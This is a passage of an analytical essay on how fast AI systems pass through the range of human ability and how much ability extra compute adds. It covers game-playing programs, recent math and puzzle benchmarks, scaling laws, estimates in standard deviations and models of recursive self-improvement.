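According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to above that of the best human player. In 1957, a program had an Elo rating of about 800, which is typical of a beginner. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match did not prove that it was the stronger player overall. In 2006, the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, while the top human rating was Kasparov's 2851. The early ratings come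 from a chart that cites no sources, so the 49 years is approximate, but no plausible correction would reduce it to a few months.

Draughts took nearly as long. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), a program that appeared on television in 1956 could probably play at least as well as a beginner. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that machines took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft.

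Go programs took decades to cross the human range, though they crossed the last part quickly. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987. No program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, but six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. This late progress made the whole crossing look much faster than it was, and Alexander had once used it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

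Only image recognition fits the picture of a narrow human range. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what an image shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19 per cent for five untrained people and an error rate of 5.1 per cent for a trained annotator. Programs did worse than the untrained people for more than 14 years, then reached 15.3 per cent in 2012 and 4.5 per cent in 2015. However, the annotator had practised on a few hundred images, whereas a chess champion has practised for most of a lifetime. Machines would have crossed the human range in chess sooner too if nobody had ever studied the game for more than a week.

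The choice of tasks probably makes machines' passage through the human range look slower than it usually is. Most of the tasks are board games, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges that the project had not properly investigated others, such as arithmetic. A commenter on Alexander's essay noted that people hold contests with machines only where both sides have a chance, which rules out tasks such as spreadsheet calculations.

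### Alexander's explanations

Alexander was convinced by Grace's data but still found Yudkowsky's picture compelling, and he tried several ways to reconcile the two on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He thought harmful mutations could explain why people differ, but not why their differences would be large compared with the difference between a person and a mouse.

Alexander next suggested that the brain is like a powerful gaming computer locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a building game. Its owner can get a calculator only by building one out of the game's blocks, and it will be absurdly slow. The brain may likewise have evolved for climbing trees and catching things, so that most people can play chess only in a clumsy, indirect way, while a few can apply much more of their brain to it. The human range in chess would then be wide because people differ in how well they can repurpose their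 brains. Alexander himself objected that driving relies on the skills the brain evolved for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have spent some time between the worst drivers and the best.

The cars suggested another explanation. They reacted faster than people and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or an animal in the road. A machine might therefore seem to be within the human range when it was much better than people at some parts of a task and much worse at others. Alexander was surprised that the average fell within that range so often. The commenter's point about contests partly explains this, since people tend to compare themselves with machines when their overall performance is close.

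Alexander's last suggestion was the "zoological IQ", the idea that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is large. He cited brain sizes of 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. He said the spread among the men was about equal to the gap between the smallest of their brains and a chimpanzee's. By his figures, the spread is 450 and the gap is 550 to 775, so he overstated the similarity. Brain size is also a weak guide to intelligence.

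This explanation predicts that machines will take a long time to cross the wide human range, but it leaves open the possibility of intelligence far above that range. If evolution took humans so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once a mind has the right basic design. Alexander compared intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen.

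### Faster crossings since 2025

Each program in Grace's histories performed a single task. Language models learn from a huge range of text before anyone tests them on a particular task, and on some recent tests they have passed through the human range in months.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains research-level problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. In July 2025 the best model solved 6.3 per cent of them and most leading models solved none (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 97.6 per cent for its new model GPT-6 Astra, in a table that the software company Vellum reproduces. GPT-6.1 Sol got a perfect score in a run by Epoch on 29 September, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*,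 a collection of published results.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in the meantime, in June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. These changes can't explain most of the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 12 corrected problems as well as its original three, it would have scored only about 35 per cent on the new set. OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain the rise either. OpenAI funded the test and could see 28 of the original 48 private problems, but Astra's score implies only about one failure, so it must have solved nearly all the problems Epoch kept back.

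ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the organisation ARC Prize, asks players to work out the rules and goal of small turn-based games without instructions, which ordinary people do well. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* put the best AI score at about 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, using the standard software that gives every model the same simple way to keep notes.

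Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. It then needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. The people were roughly 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not chosen for skill at puzzles.

Scores depend so much on the software around the model that it is hard to say when machines passed through the human range. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the better software even with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers of Strands Agents, another such program, claim 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16 per cent.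 If they are right, part of the apparent progress between July and September came from changes in the test conditions.

Time horizons, which measure the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, have also risen quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, added in August 2025, a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

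METR (2026) had few long tasks in its suite. Only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent has to be extrapolated, and a few faulty tasks or lucky runs could move the estimate by many hours.

### What current systems still do worse

AI models that score highly in mathematics and programming do much worse at some other tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

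These gaps have probably narrowed. OpenAI calls Astra the best model at using a computer. Astra scored 80 per cent on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks such as shopping and planning meals, while a model from December 2025 scored 49.3 per cent, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's robots have sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. But that work is much more predictable than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

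AI models are also weak at working together. Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026), a press release from November, reports that human teams won 84 per cent of their attempts at a cooperative computer game in which a virtual rope joined the players. Teams made up only of AI models, including Astra, won 14 per cent, and did worse as the teams got larger. Skillprint sells this kind of evaluation. It ran only 25 games with human teams, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. The game requires coordinated movement, so the human lead may not extend to other kinds of teamwork.

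A high score can also overstate how far an ability extends. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored only 39 per cent on a version that excluded publicly known flaws. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result on a test of recalling facts without inventing them when Google released it, but it scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

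Gemini 4 Carbon also led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 59. Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it with 65. The index compares models with one another, not with people.

### Tests that people have to set

Most tests can show that machines have reached human performance, but not how far they have exceeded it. Somebody has to write each FrontierMath problem and know the answer, and ARC Prize used only games that people can finish.

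Suppose one machine solves 98 per cent of all problems of a certain kind and another solves 99.9 per cent. The first fails 20 times as often, but on a test with 43 problems it has a 42 per cent chance of a perfect score, and the second has a 96 per cent chance. A single test might therefore not show the difference between them.

Mistakes in a test can lower the limit still further. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final corrections affected 42 per cent of the problems, including 19 of the original 50 in Tier 4. If a correct answer to each of those 19 had been marked wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62 per cent on that tier.

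Open problems avoid this limit. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day. The result goes beyond what people had managed in 18 years, but we can't tell how far beyond from a single success.

### Chess and Go after the champions

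Games are the main exception, because the rules decide who wins and machines can keep playing each other after people can no longer compete. By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, compared with the human record of 2882 that Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. If the two ratings are comparable, Carlsen at his best would score about two points in a hundred games against the program. The comparison is rough, because programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs. Machines may also have helped raise the human record, since top players now learn from them.

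Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, while they were within the human range, and about 47 a year between 2006 and 2020, when they were above it. The pace barely changed when they passed the world champion, which supports Yudkowsky's view that the best human is not a natural stopping point. However, they spent 49 years within the human range, which counts against his view that the range is narrow. By 2020, they were about a third as far above the record human rating as that record is above a beginner's rating.

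Go programs improved faster than chess programs after surpassing people. In October 2017 a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, five months earlier. That is a lead of about 360 Elo points, which chess programs would take more than seven years to gain at their usual pace. The improvement against people may be smaller, because a new version can improve more against its predecessor than against other opponents.

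Machines can also run out of room to improve beyond the human level, as happened in draughts. In 2007 researchers worked out how either side can force a draw from the starting position, so no later program could do better than draw against a perfect opponent, though it might still get better at beating weak ones.

### Why the width differs by task

The human range is wide in chess and Go partly because people have studied them for so long. A beginner barely knows the rules, while a champion has years of practice and can draw on centuries of other people's analysis. The gap between a typical adult and the best one is much smaller for recognising a dog in a photograph. If machines improve at the same pace in both kinds of skill, they should take longer to cross the human range in those where training makes a large difference.

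The time a machine takes to pass through the human range also depends on where the measurement starts. Nearly everyone would score zero on FrontierMath's Tier 4, so it covers only the top of the human range in mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with ordinary people, and its designers chose games that machines could not yet play. Neither test shows how long machines took to go from the worst human performance to the best, so the short times between low and high scores are not directly comparable with the 49 years for chess.

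Early chess programs also improved slowly because of their method of search. A commenter on Alexander's essay noted that the programs examined every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth. If each further move multiplies the positions by 30, a computer has to become 30 times faster to look one move further ahead. With speed doubling every two years, that takes about ten years. Strong human players ignore most possible moves, and AlphaGo learned to do something similar.

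On past trends, machines seem unlikely to go from the level of an average person to Einstein's in a day, at least in intelligence as a whole. The same model can be better than nearly everyone at research mathematics and worse than a casual team at a cooperative game, so machines have entered and left the human range at different times in different tasks. Past crossing times would be a poor guide, however, if AI systems began to speed up their own development. AI Impacts acknowledges this, but notes that the width of the human range compared with the distance below it would still be informative.

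## How much ability more computation buys

How far machines could go beyond the range of human ability depends partly on how much ability more computation adds. Several writers have estimated what an AI system gains each time its effective compute grows tenfold. The highest estimate is about six times the lowest.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token, a measure of error, is −ln *p*. The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

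Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When they divided the computation well between a larger model and more training, the loss followed a simple formula:

*L* = (*C*<sub>c</sub> / *C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

*L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*<sub>c</sub> is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, which cuts it by 11 per cent. Each further tenfold increase cuts 11 per cent from a smaller loss, so the gains shrink. The table starts from a loss of 3. Its last column gives the number of equally likely tokens that a model with that loss is in effect choosing between.

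| Compute | Loss | Reduction | Tokens to choose between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | | 20 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 14 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 8 |

The formula held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Developers have to enlarge the model and its training text together. Kaplan's group estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a constant for the loss that remains however much compute developers use. It treats the law as a description of a particular set of experiments, because the slope varies from one set to another.

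The philosopher Toby Ord is less impressed by these curves than many AI developers are. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that halving the loss takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given loss, but he thinks they leave the curve just as steep. He also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before and were each noticeably better. By Kaplan's formula, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19 per cent, so a modest fall in loss can evidently accompany a large change in what a model can do.

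### From loss to ability

Suppose a detective story of 100,000 tokens has ten suspects and reveals the murderer's name in a single token. A model that has solved the case predicts the name with near certainty, while one that hasn't gives it a probability of one in ten. The second model's loss on that token is 2.3, which adds 0.000023 to its average loss over the book. A curve of average loss would barely show the difference between the two models.

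*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project. On just 18 of them (39 per cent), performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On others it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly or showed no trend. Some of this irregularity probably comes from how the experiments were set up. One test seemed to have no trend across models with similar losses, but a trend appeared across models with a wider range of losses.

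Other results are more encouraging. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of different sizes, trained in different ways, all fell on a single curve relating loss to performance. However, for tests on which small models scored little better than chance, it measured how well models predicted the correct answer instead of whether they produced it, so that part of the result relates one measure of prediction to another. A lower loss is generally a good sign, but researchers still have to measure how much it improves performance on each task.

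Training compute is also only one of the things that affect a model's ability. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with equal compute on different data performed differently on the same tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can change its performance substantially with no more initial training. Models can also do better by computing for longer before they answer. Any estimate of how much ability a tenfold increase in training compute adds therefore depends on what else developers changed.

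### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, gave one of the most detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025). He wanted to know how much better algorithms would improve AI systems once those systems could do all the work of an AI company's researchers.

He first measured ability by rank, and estimated that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a system's rank in a profession twentyfold, for example from 1,000th best to 50th. To extend the scale past first place, he imagines extra Earths, so a tenfold improvement on the best person means matching the best person from ten Earths. He decided that this measure made progress above the human range look too slow. He thinks the best Go program anyone could build now with a large budget would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

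He therefore prefers standard deviations (SDs), and assumes that ability in a profession follows a bell curve. For a profession with two million members, his conversion is:

| SDs above the median | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | about 300,000th |
| 2 | about 50,000th |
| 3 | about 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | just above the best |
| 6 | best from 500 Earths |
| 7 | best from 400,000 Earths |

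His evidence starts with exams that both people and AI models have taken. A gain of one SD moves a test-taker from the 50th percentile to the 84th, or from the 84th to the 98th. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, he found gains of 0.5 SD on the SAT, a test for American college applicants, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. He summarises the difference as about 1 SD and puts GPT-4's effective compute at 10 to 30 times GPT-3.5's, which implies a gain of 0.7 to 1 SD for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

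The result was similar for OpenAI's reasoning models. On contests in programming and mathematics, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but Greenblatt had to guess the increase from o1-preview to o1.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, suggests a higher figure. In one training run, it rose from roughly the level of the 1,000th best player to somewhat above the best as its training compute grew less than threefold. Greenblatt counts that rise as about 1.9 standard deviations and infers a gain of 2 to 4 per tenfold increase in compute. He warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and thinks the figure might be closer to 1 if the program could not search ahead during play.

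Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in computation raises ability by 1.2 standard deviations (SD). The same increase also allows three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. After six such increases, a system that started slightly below the best people would be about 6 SD above them, and roughly a thousand times as many copies could run at nearly four times the speed. His estimate is higher than the results for language models because brain size suggests larger gains, and because he expects returns to be higher by the time AI can do all AI research. He thinks current gains are probably smaller.

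He calls the post unusually speculative, gives his estimate "huge error bars", and says that returns could fall sharply just beyond the human range even if nobody has seen them fall within it. The unit is also a problem. The system in his example would be about 11 SD above the median. On a bell curve, finding one such person would take about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> Earths, and he expects real human variation to run out at 7 to 9 SD. Past that point, an SD no longer describes a difference between any two people. It extrapolates from whatever makes people differ, and the figure depends entirely on the assumption that the bell curve continues.

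### Brain size as a guide

Greenblatt's highest figures come from comparing people's brains. He takes one SD of brain volume to be about 12 per cent, and assumes that it goes with 0.3 SD of IQ. Twenty successive increases of 12 per cent make a brain nearly ten times as large, so if compute is proportional to volume, ten times the compute adds 20 × 0.3, or 6 SD. But AI developers normally use some of any extra compute to train on more data, so ten times the compute makes a model only about three times as large, which halves the result to 3 SD. With other adjustments, he arrives at a range of 2 to 6 SD.

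This calculation depends on the correlation between brain volume and IQ. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a modest correlation of 0.24. Different ways of analysing the studies gave values from 0.10 to 0.37, and selective reporting had probably inflated the result somewhat. Using 0.24 instead of 0.3 reduces Greenblatt's figure from 6 SD to 4.8 SD. A correlation of 0.10 would give 2 SD, and 0.37 would give 7.4 SD.

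A correlation doesn't show that a larger brain would by itself raise IQ by this much. Greenblatt mentions that ageing both shrinks the brain and lowers scores in other ways, and that harmful mutations may do the same. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that men and women differ substantially in average brain size but very little, if at all, in average intelligence.

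The rule also fails when applied to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, which is nearly 10 SD of brain volume below the human average. At 0.3 SD of IQ per SD of brain volume, a person with a brain that small should have an IQ of about 56. People with that score can usually hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. If the rule is this far off for brains three times smaller, it is a weak basis for predicting the effect of making them ten times larger.

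### The logarithmic argument

An essay on an AI forum in 2026 compares benchmarks with IQ tests. It reasons as follows:

1. AI models typically go from 10 to 90 per cent on a benchmark while effective compute grows about tenfold.
2. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ question goes from 10 to 90 per cent over about 50 IQ points.
3. A tenfold increase in effective compute is therefore worth about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SD.

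The essay allows for a range of 25 to 100 points. In the discussion below it, its author describes the span from 3 SD below average to 3 SD above as close to two orders of magnitude of compute, or about 3 SD per tenfold increase. He was surprised that the human range was so wide.

If this is right, intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute and of the data needed to use it, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of IQ points. A machine would need 18 such increases over an average person to reach an IQ of 1,000. The author guesses that a computer powered by the sun's whole output might have 25 orders of magnitude more compute than today's AI chips, which would add only 1,000 to 1,500 points. He concludes that an IQ of 3,000, which people on the forum sometimes mention, may be physically impossible.

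IQ scores this high have no meaning, so the argument makes more sense as a count of steps, each of which turns problems a system usually fails into ones it usually solves. A commenter objected that even these steps are partly artificial. Test designers choose questions so that current models get some right and some wrong, so the curves would look much the same no matter how fast AI was improving. The width of a benchmark's curve also depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty, whereas the IQ figure is for single questions.

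Some more direct evidence suggests a lower rate. On one set of unpublished IQ puzzles, the best AI scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew about tenfold a year, as the essay assumes, scores rose 1 to 1.3 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, close to Greenblatt's figure. The essay treats this rate as a lower limit because models' uneven abilities slow the rise in whole-test scores.

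| Basis of the estimate | SDs per tenfold | Compute needed to gain 6 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Exams and contests taken by language models | about 1 | 1,000,000 times |
| Greenblatt's overall figure | 1.2 | 100,000 times |
| Benchmarks compared with IQ questions | 3.3 | about 60 times |
| Brain size, at the top of Greenblatt's range | 6 | 10 times |

Logarithmic growth in ability would rule out the most extreme claims about superintelligence, but it would not make machines safe to compete with. According to the essay, a machine 100 points ahead could look for situations where the outcome depends on problems it can solve and its opponent can't. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 50 points, that lead would take only a hundred times as much compute.

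### Similar brains, very different achievements

In *scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), the AI researcher Beren Millidge described a puzzle that affects all of these estimates. Human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two, and by Kaplan's figures, doubling a language model's parameters lowers its loss by only 5 per cent. If brains followed a similar law, people should be nearly equal in ability. Yet a small number of exceptionally able people make most intellectual advances, while others struggle with simple mental tasks.

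Millidge offered four possible explanations:

- near the lowest possible loss, a tiny further improvement may make a great many more tasks solvable;
- the differences may be small on any objective scale, and people notice them because they pay attention to tasks that some can do and others can't;
- the differences may have little to do with size, and come instead from harmful mutations that make the brain's signals noisier;
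- people's brains may differ in their fine wiring, so that some gain more than others from the same size.

He favoured a mixture of the first and third, with a little of the second. If the first is right, scaling laws greatly understate the gain in ability from more compute. If the third is right, which resembles Grace's yard of broken rocket cars, an undamaged brain of ordinary size could be far more capable than any that has existed. That would make it more plausible that AI could far exceed people, but it would also make the spread of human ability very weak evidence of how much compute adds to ability.

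Several replies supported the third explanation. Researchers can train the same model at two sizes and change nothing else, but no two brains differ only in size. One commenter compared brains to models whose settings vary slightly at random and whose chips sometimes multiply wrongly. Averaging over a species cancels much of this noise, so brain size could matter a great deal between species and still predict individual ability poorly. Another commenter thought motivation was at least as important, because a child who thinks about mathematics all day gets far more practice than one who doesn't.

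Achievement can also vary much more than ability. If each extra SD tripled the value of a scientist's work, someone 3 SD above average would produce 27 times as much as an average scientist, even though their brains might be hard to tell apart. If the tripling continued, a machine 6 SD above the best scientist would produce 729 times as much as that scientist. Greenblatt sees some evidence of such a pattern, because the best AI researchers seem much more productive than the typical researcher at the same company. Nobody knows how far the pattern continues.

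### One tenfold from chimpanzee to human

Humans and chimpanzees are the only case where a difference in compute may have accompanied an intelligence gap as large as the one between humans and animals. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, estimated that a human brain gets perhaps ten times as much effective training compute as a chimpanzee's. The human brain is about three times as large and learns for about twice as long, because childhood lasts longer, and he attributed the rest to small changes in design. He gave the estimate in April 2023 in the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post that disputed his claims about the brain's energy efficiency.

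Another participant suggested that if one tenfold increase in computation took our ancestors from chimpanzee abilities to language and science, another might take machines just as far beyond people. He pointed out that one person would do far better at science than any number of chimpanzees, however fast they thought. By the same reasoning, one mind built like a human brain but three times the size might do far better than a crowd of ordinary human minds.

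Cannell drew the opposite conclusion from his own figure. He argued that the extra compute mattered mainly because it made language possible. A chimpanzee learns from its own life, whereas a person also learns from a compressed record of what earlier people discovered, and that record grows with the population. He didn't rule out another change of this kind, but he thought bigger brains alone would not produce one. He expected more compute to bring new skills and more knowledge, and thought the greatest advantage of digital minds would probably be their speed.

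The tenfold figure is a rough guess that both sides can accept. Kaplan's formula predicts that a tenfold increase in compute would reduce loss by 11 per cent, and the estimates in the table put the gain at between 1 and 6 SD. Neither seems as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. This favours Cannell's view that something other than compute accounts for most of the difference. But we would also expect this result if a little more capacity let our ancestors cross a threshold, as Cantlon and Piantadosi propose, and in that case there could be other thresholds above the human level.

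By Ord's figures, GPT-4 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which is nearly four tenfold increases. GPT-4 could do many things that GPT-2 couldn't, but the change was arguably still smaller than the one from chimpanzee to human. The comparison is uneven, though, because both models learned from human writing and so had language from the start.

Researchers could also ask how many small models it takes to match one large one. Another forum commenter guessed that doubling a model's size is usually worth more than four times as many copies. If it were worth exactly four times as many, a mind three times the size of a human one would be worth about nine people. That would be a considerable advantage, but a larger team could match it. If larger models began to solve problems that no number of smaller ones could solve together, even with plenty of time, more compute would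 provide the kind of advantage that people have over chimpanzees.

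## Whether such a gap could open within a few decades

If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a similar amount of ability, the size of the gap by a given date depends on how fast effective compute grows. Ten more years of recent trends would put machines far above any person. Those trends are unlikely to last that long unchanged, but AI systems might speed up their own development.

### Ten more years of growth

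Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would mean ten tenfold increases in a decade. The estimates from exams, IQ puzzles and Greenblatt's overall judgement fall within 1 to 1.4 SD per tenfold increase, so a system that started at the level of an average person would finish the decade 10 to 14 SD above it. If growth stopped after five years, the system would gain 5 to 7 SD. In the profession of two million people that Greenblatt considers, a gain of 5 SD would make the system slightly better than the best member, and a gain of 7 SD would make it as good as the best member from 400,000 Earths.

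That estimate includes spending growth of 2.5-fold a year, which can't last for ten years because spending would have to rise about 9,500-fold. Even if AI companies started by spending only $100 billion a year on hardware, they would end up spending about $950 trillion a year, several times what the whole world produces. Genewein and colleagues also consider a case where spending stops growing and only hardware and algorithms improve, and they cautiously put that growth at fourfold a year. The table includes five years of that slower growth, and a case where only the price of computation improves.

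| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year for ten years | 10 billion times | 10 to 14 SD |
| Tenfold a year for five years, then fourfold for five | 100 million times | 8 to 11 SD |
| Tenfold a year for five years, then nothing | 100,000 times | 5 to 7 SD |
| 1.5 times a year for thirty years | 190,000 times | 5 to 7 SD |

Computation has become cheaper at about the rate in the last row for sixty years. Another thirty years at that rate would take a system from average human ability to a level that only about one person in 3.5 million reaches, and possibly beyond anyone alive, even if spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving.

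All four rows assume that each tenfold increase in compute keeps adding 1 to 1.4 SD above the human range, where nobody has measured the gain. At half that rate, ten years of tenfold annual growth would add only 5 to 7 SD. The rows also assume that a system of average human ability already exists, and that developers use the extra compute to make it more capable instead of running more copies. An SD measures differences between people, so we can't tell from a figure of 7 or 14 whether the gap would resemble the one between people and chimpanzees.

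Even if machines stopped becoming more capable, cheaper computation would help them get ahead by allowing more copies to run. If the cost of computation fell by a factor of four each year, an AI workload that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. An organisation could then run a million copies for what one costs now.

### How improvement could feed on itself

Progress could be much faster if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. This would lead to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement helped enough with the next, though I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can.

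In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that a system could improve itself forever and still gain little. Suppose its first redesign raises its intelligence by half, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Its intelligence, as a multiple of its starting level, is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never reaches 2. Chalmers avoids this outcome by assuming that design ability grows at least in proportion to intelligence.

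Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from economics to examine when growth would speed up. There are more than twenty authors, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The model is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

- *A* is the quality of AI software, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves.
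- *E* is the amount of research effort.
- *λ* is how much extra effort speeds up progress.
- *β* is how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software gets better.

Once AI systems do all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. The outcome then depends on the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*. The table shows three cases, all of which assume that *λ* is 1 and that the first doubling of software quality takes a year.

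| *r* | Length of the first three doublings | Improvement after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24 and 48 months | 4 times |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 8 times |
| 2 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | over 60 times |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the artificial workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and fades if *r* is below 1. Chalmers's assumption corresponds roughly to an *r* of at least 1.

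### Whether research gets harder too quickly

Thorstad considers the growth needed for an intelligence explosion implausible, partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. The usual example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others (2020) that maintaining this pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

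That finding weakens the case for an explosion less than it seems to. Over forty years, transistor counts doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. That is nearly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort, or an *r* close to 5 in the model. If better chips had produced proportionally more chip designers, progress would have accelerated even though each idea was harder to find. Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom's measure of effort includes equipment as well as people, so the figure for researchers alone would be lower.

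Adding researchers would also be much easier if they were programs. According to Genewein and colleagues, a company could have 18 times as many running within hours by taking computers off other work, whereas the chip industry needed decades to expand its staff that much.

For AI research itself, Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the estimates are very uncertain, and two of the three 90 per cent ranges extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. The estimates could be too high, because computing power grew over the same period and may explain some of the progress. They could also be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

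On the average of the central estimates, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. By then software would be about 500 times as efficient as at the start, whereas at today's pace it would be 14 times as efficient. If each tenfold increase adds 1 to 1.4 standard deviations, the gain over that year and a half would be 3 to 4 standard deviations, roughly the distance from a typical professional to one of the best.

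Taken literally, the model then fits infinitely many doublings into the next seven weeks. Chan and colleagues accept that it must fail before that, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The final size of the gap would depend heavily on when the acceleration stopped, which the model cannot predict.

### How close AI is to accelerating itself

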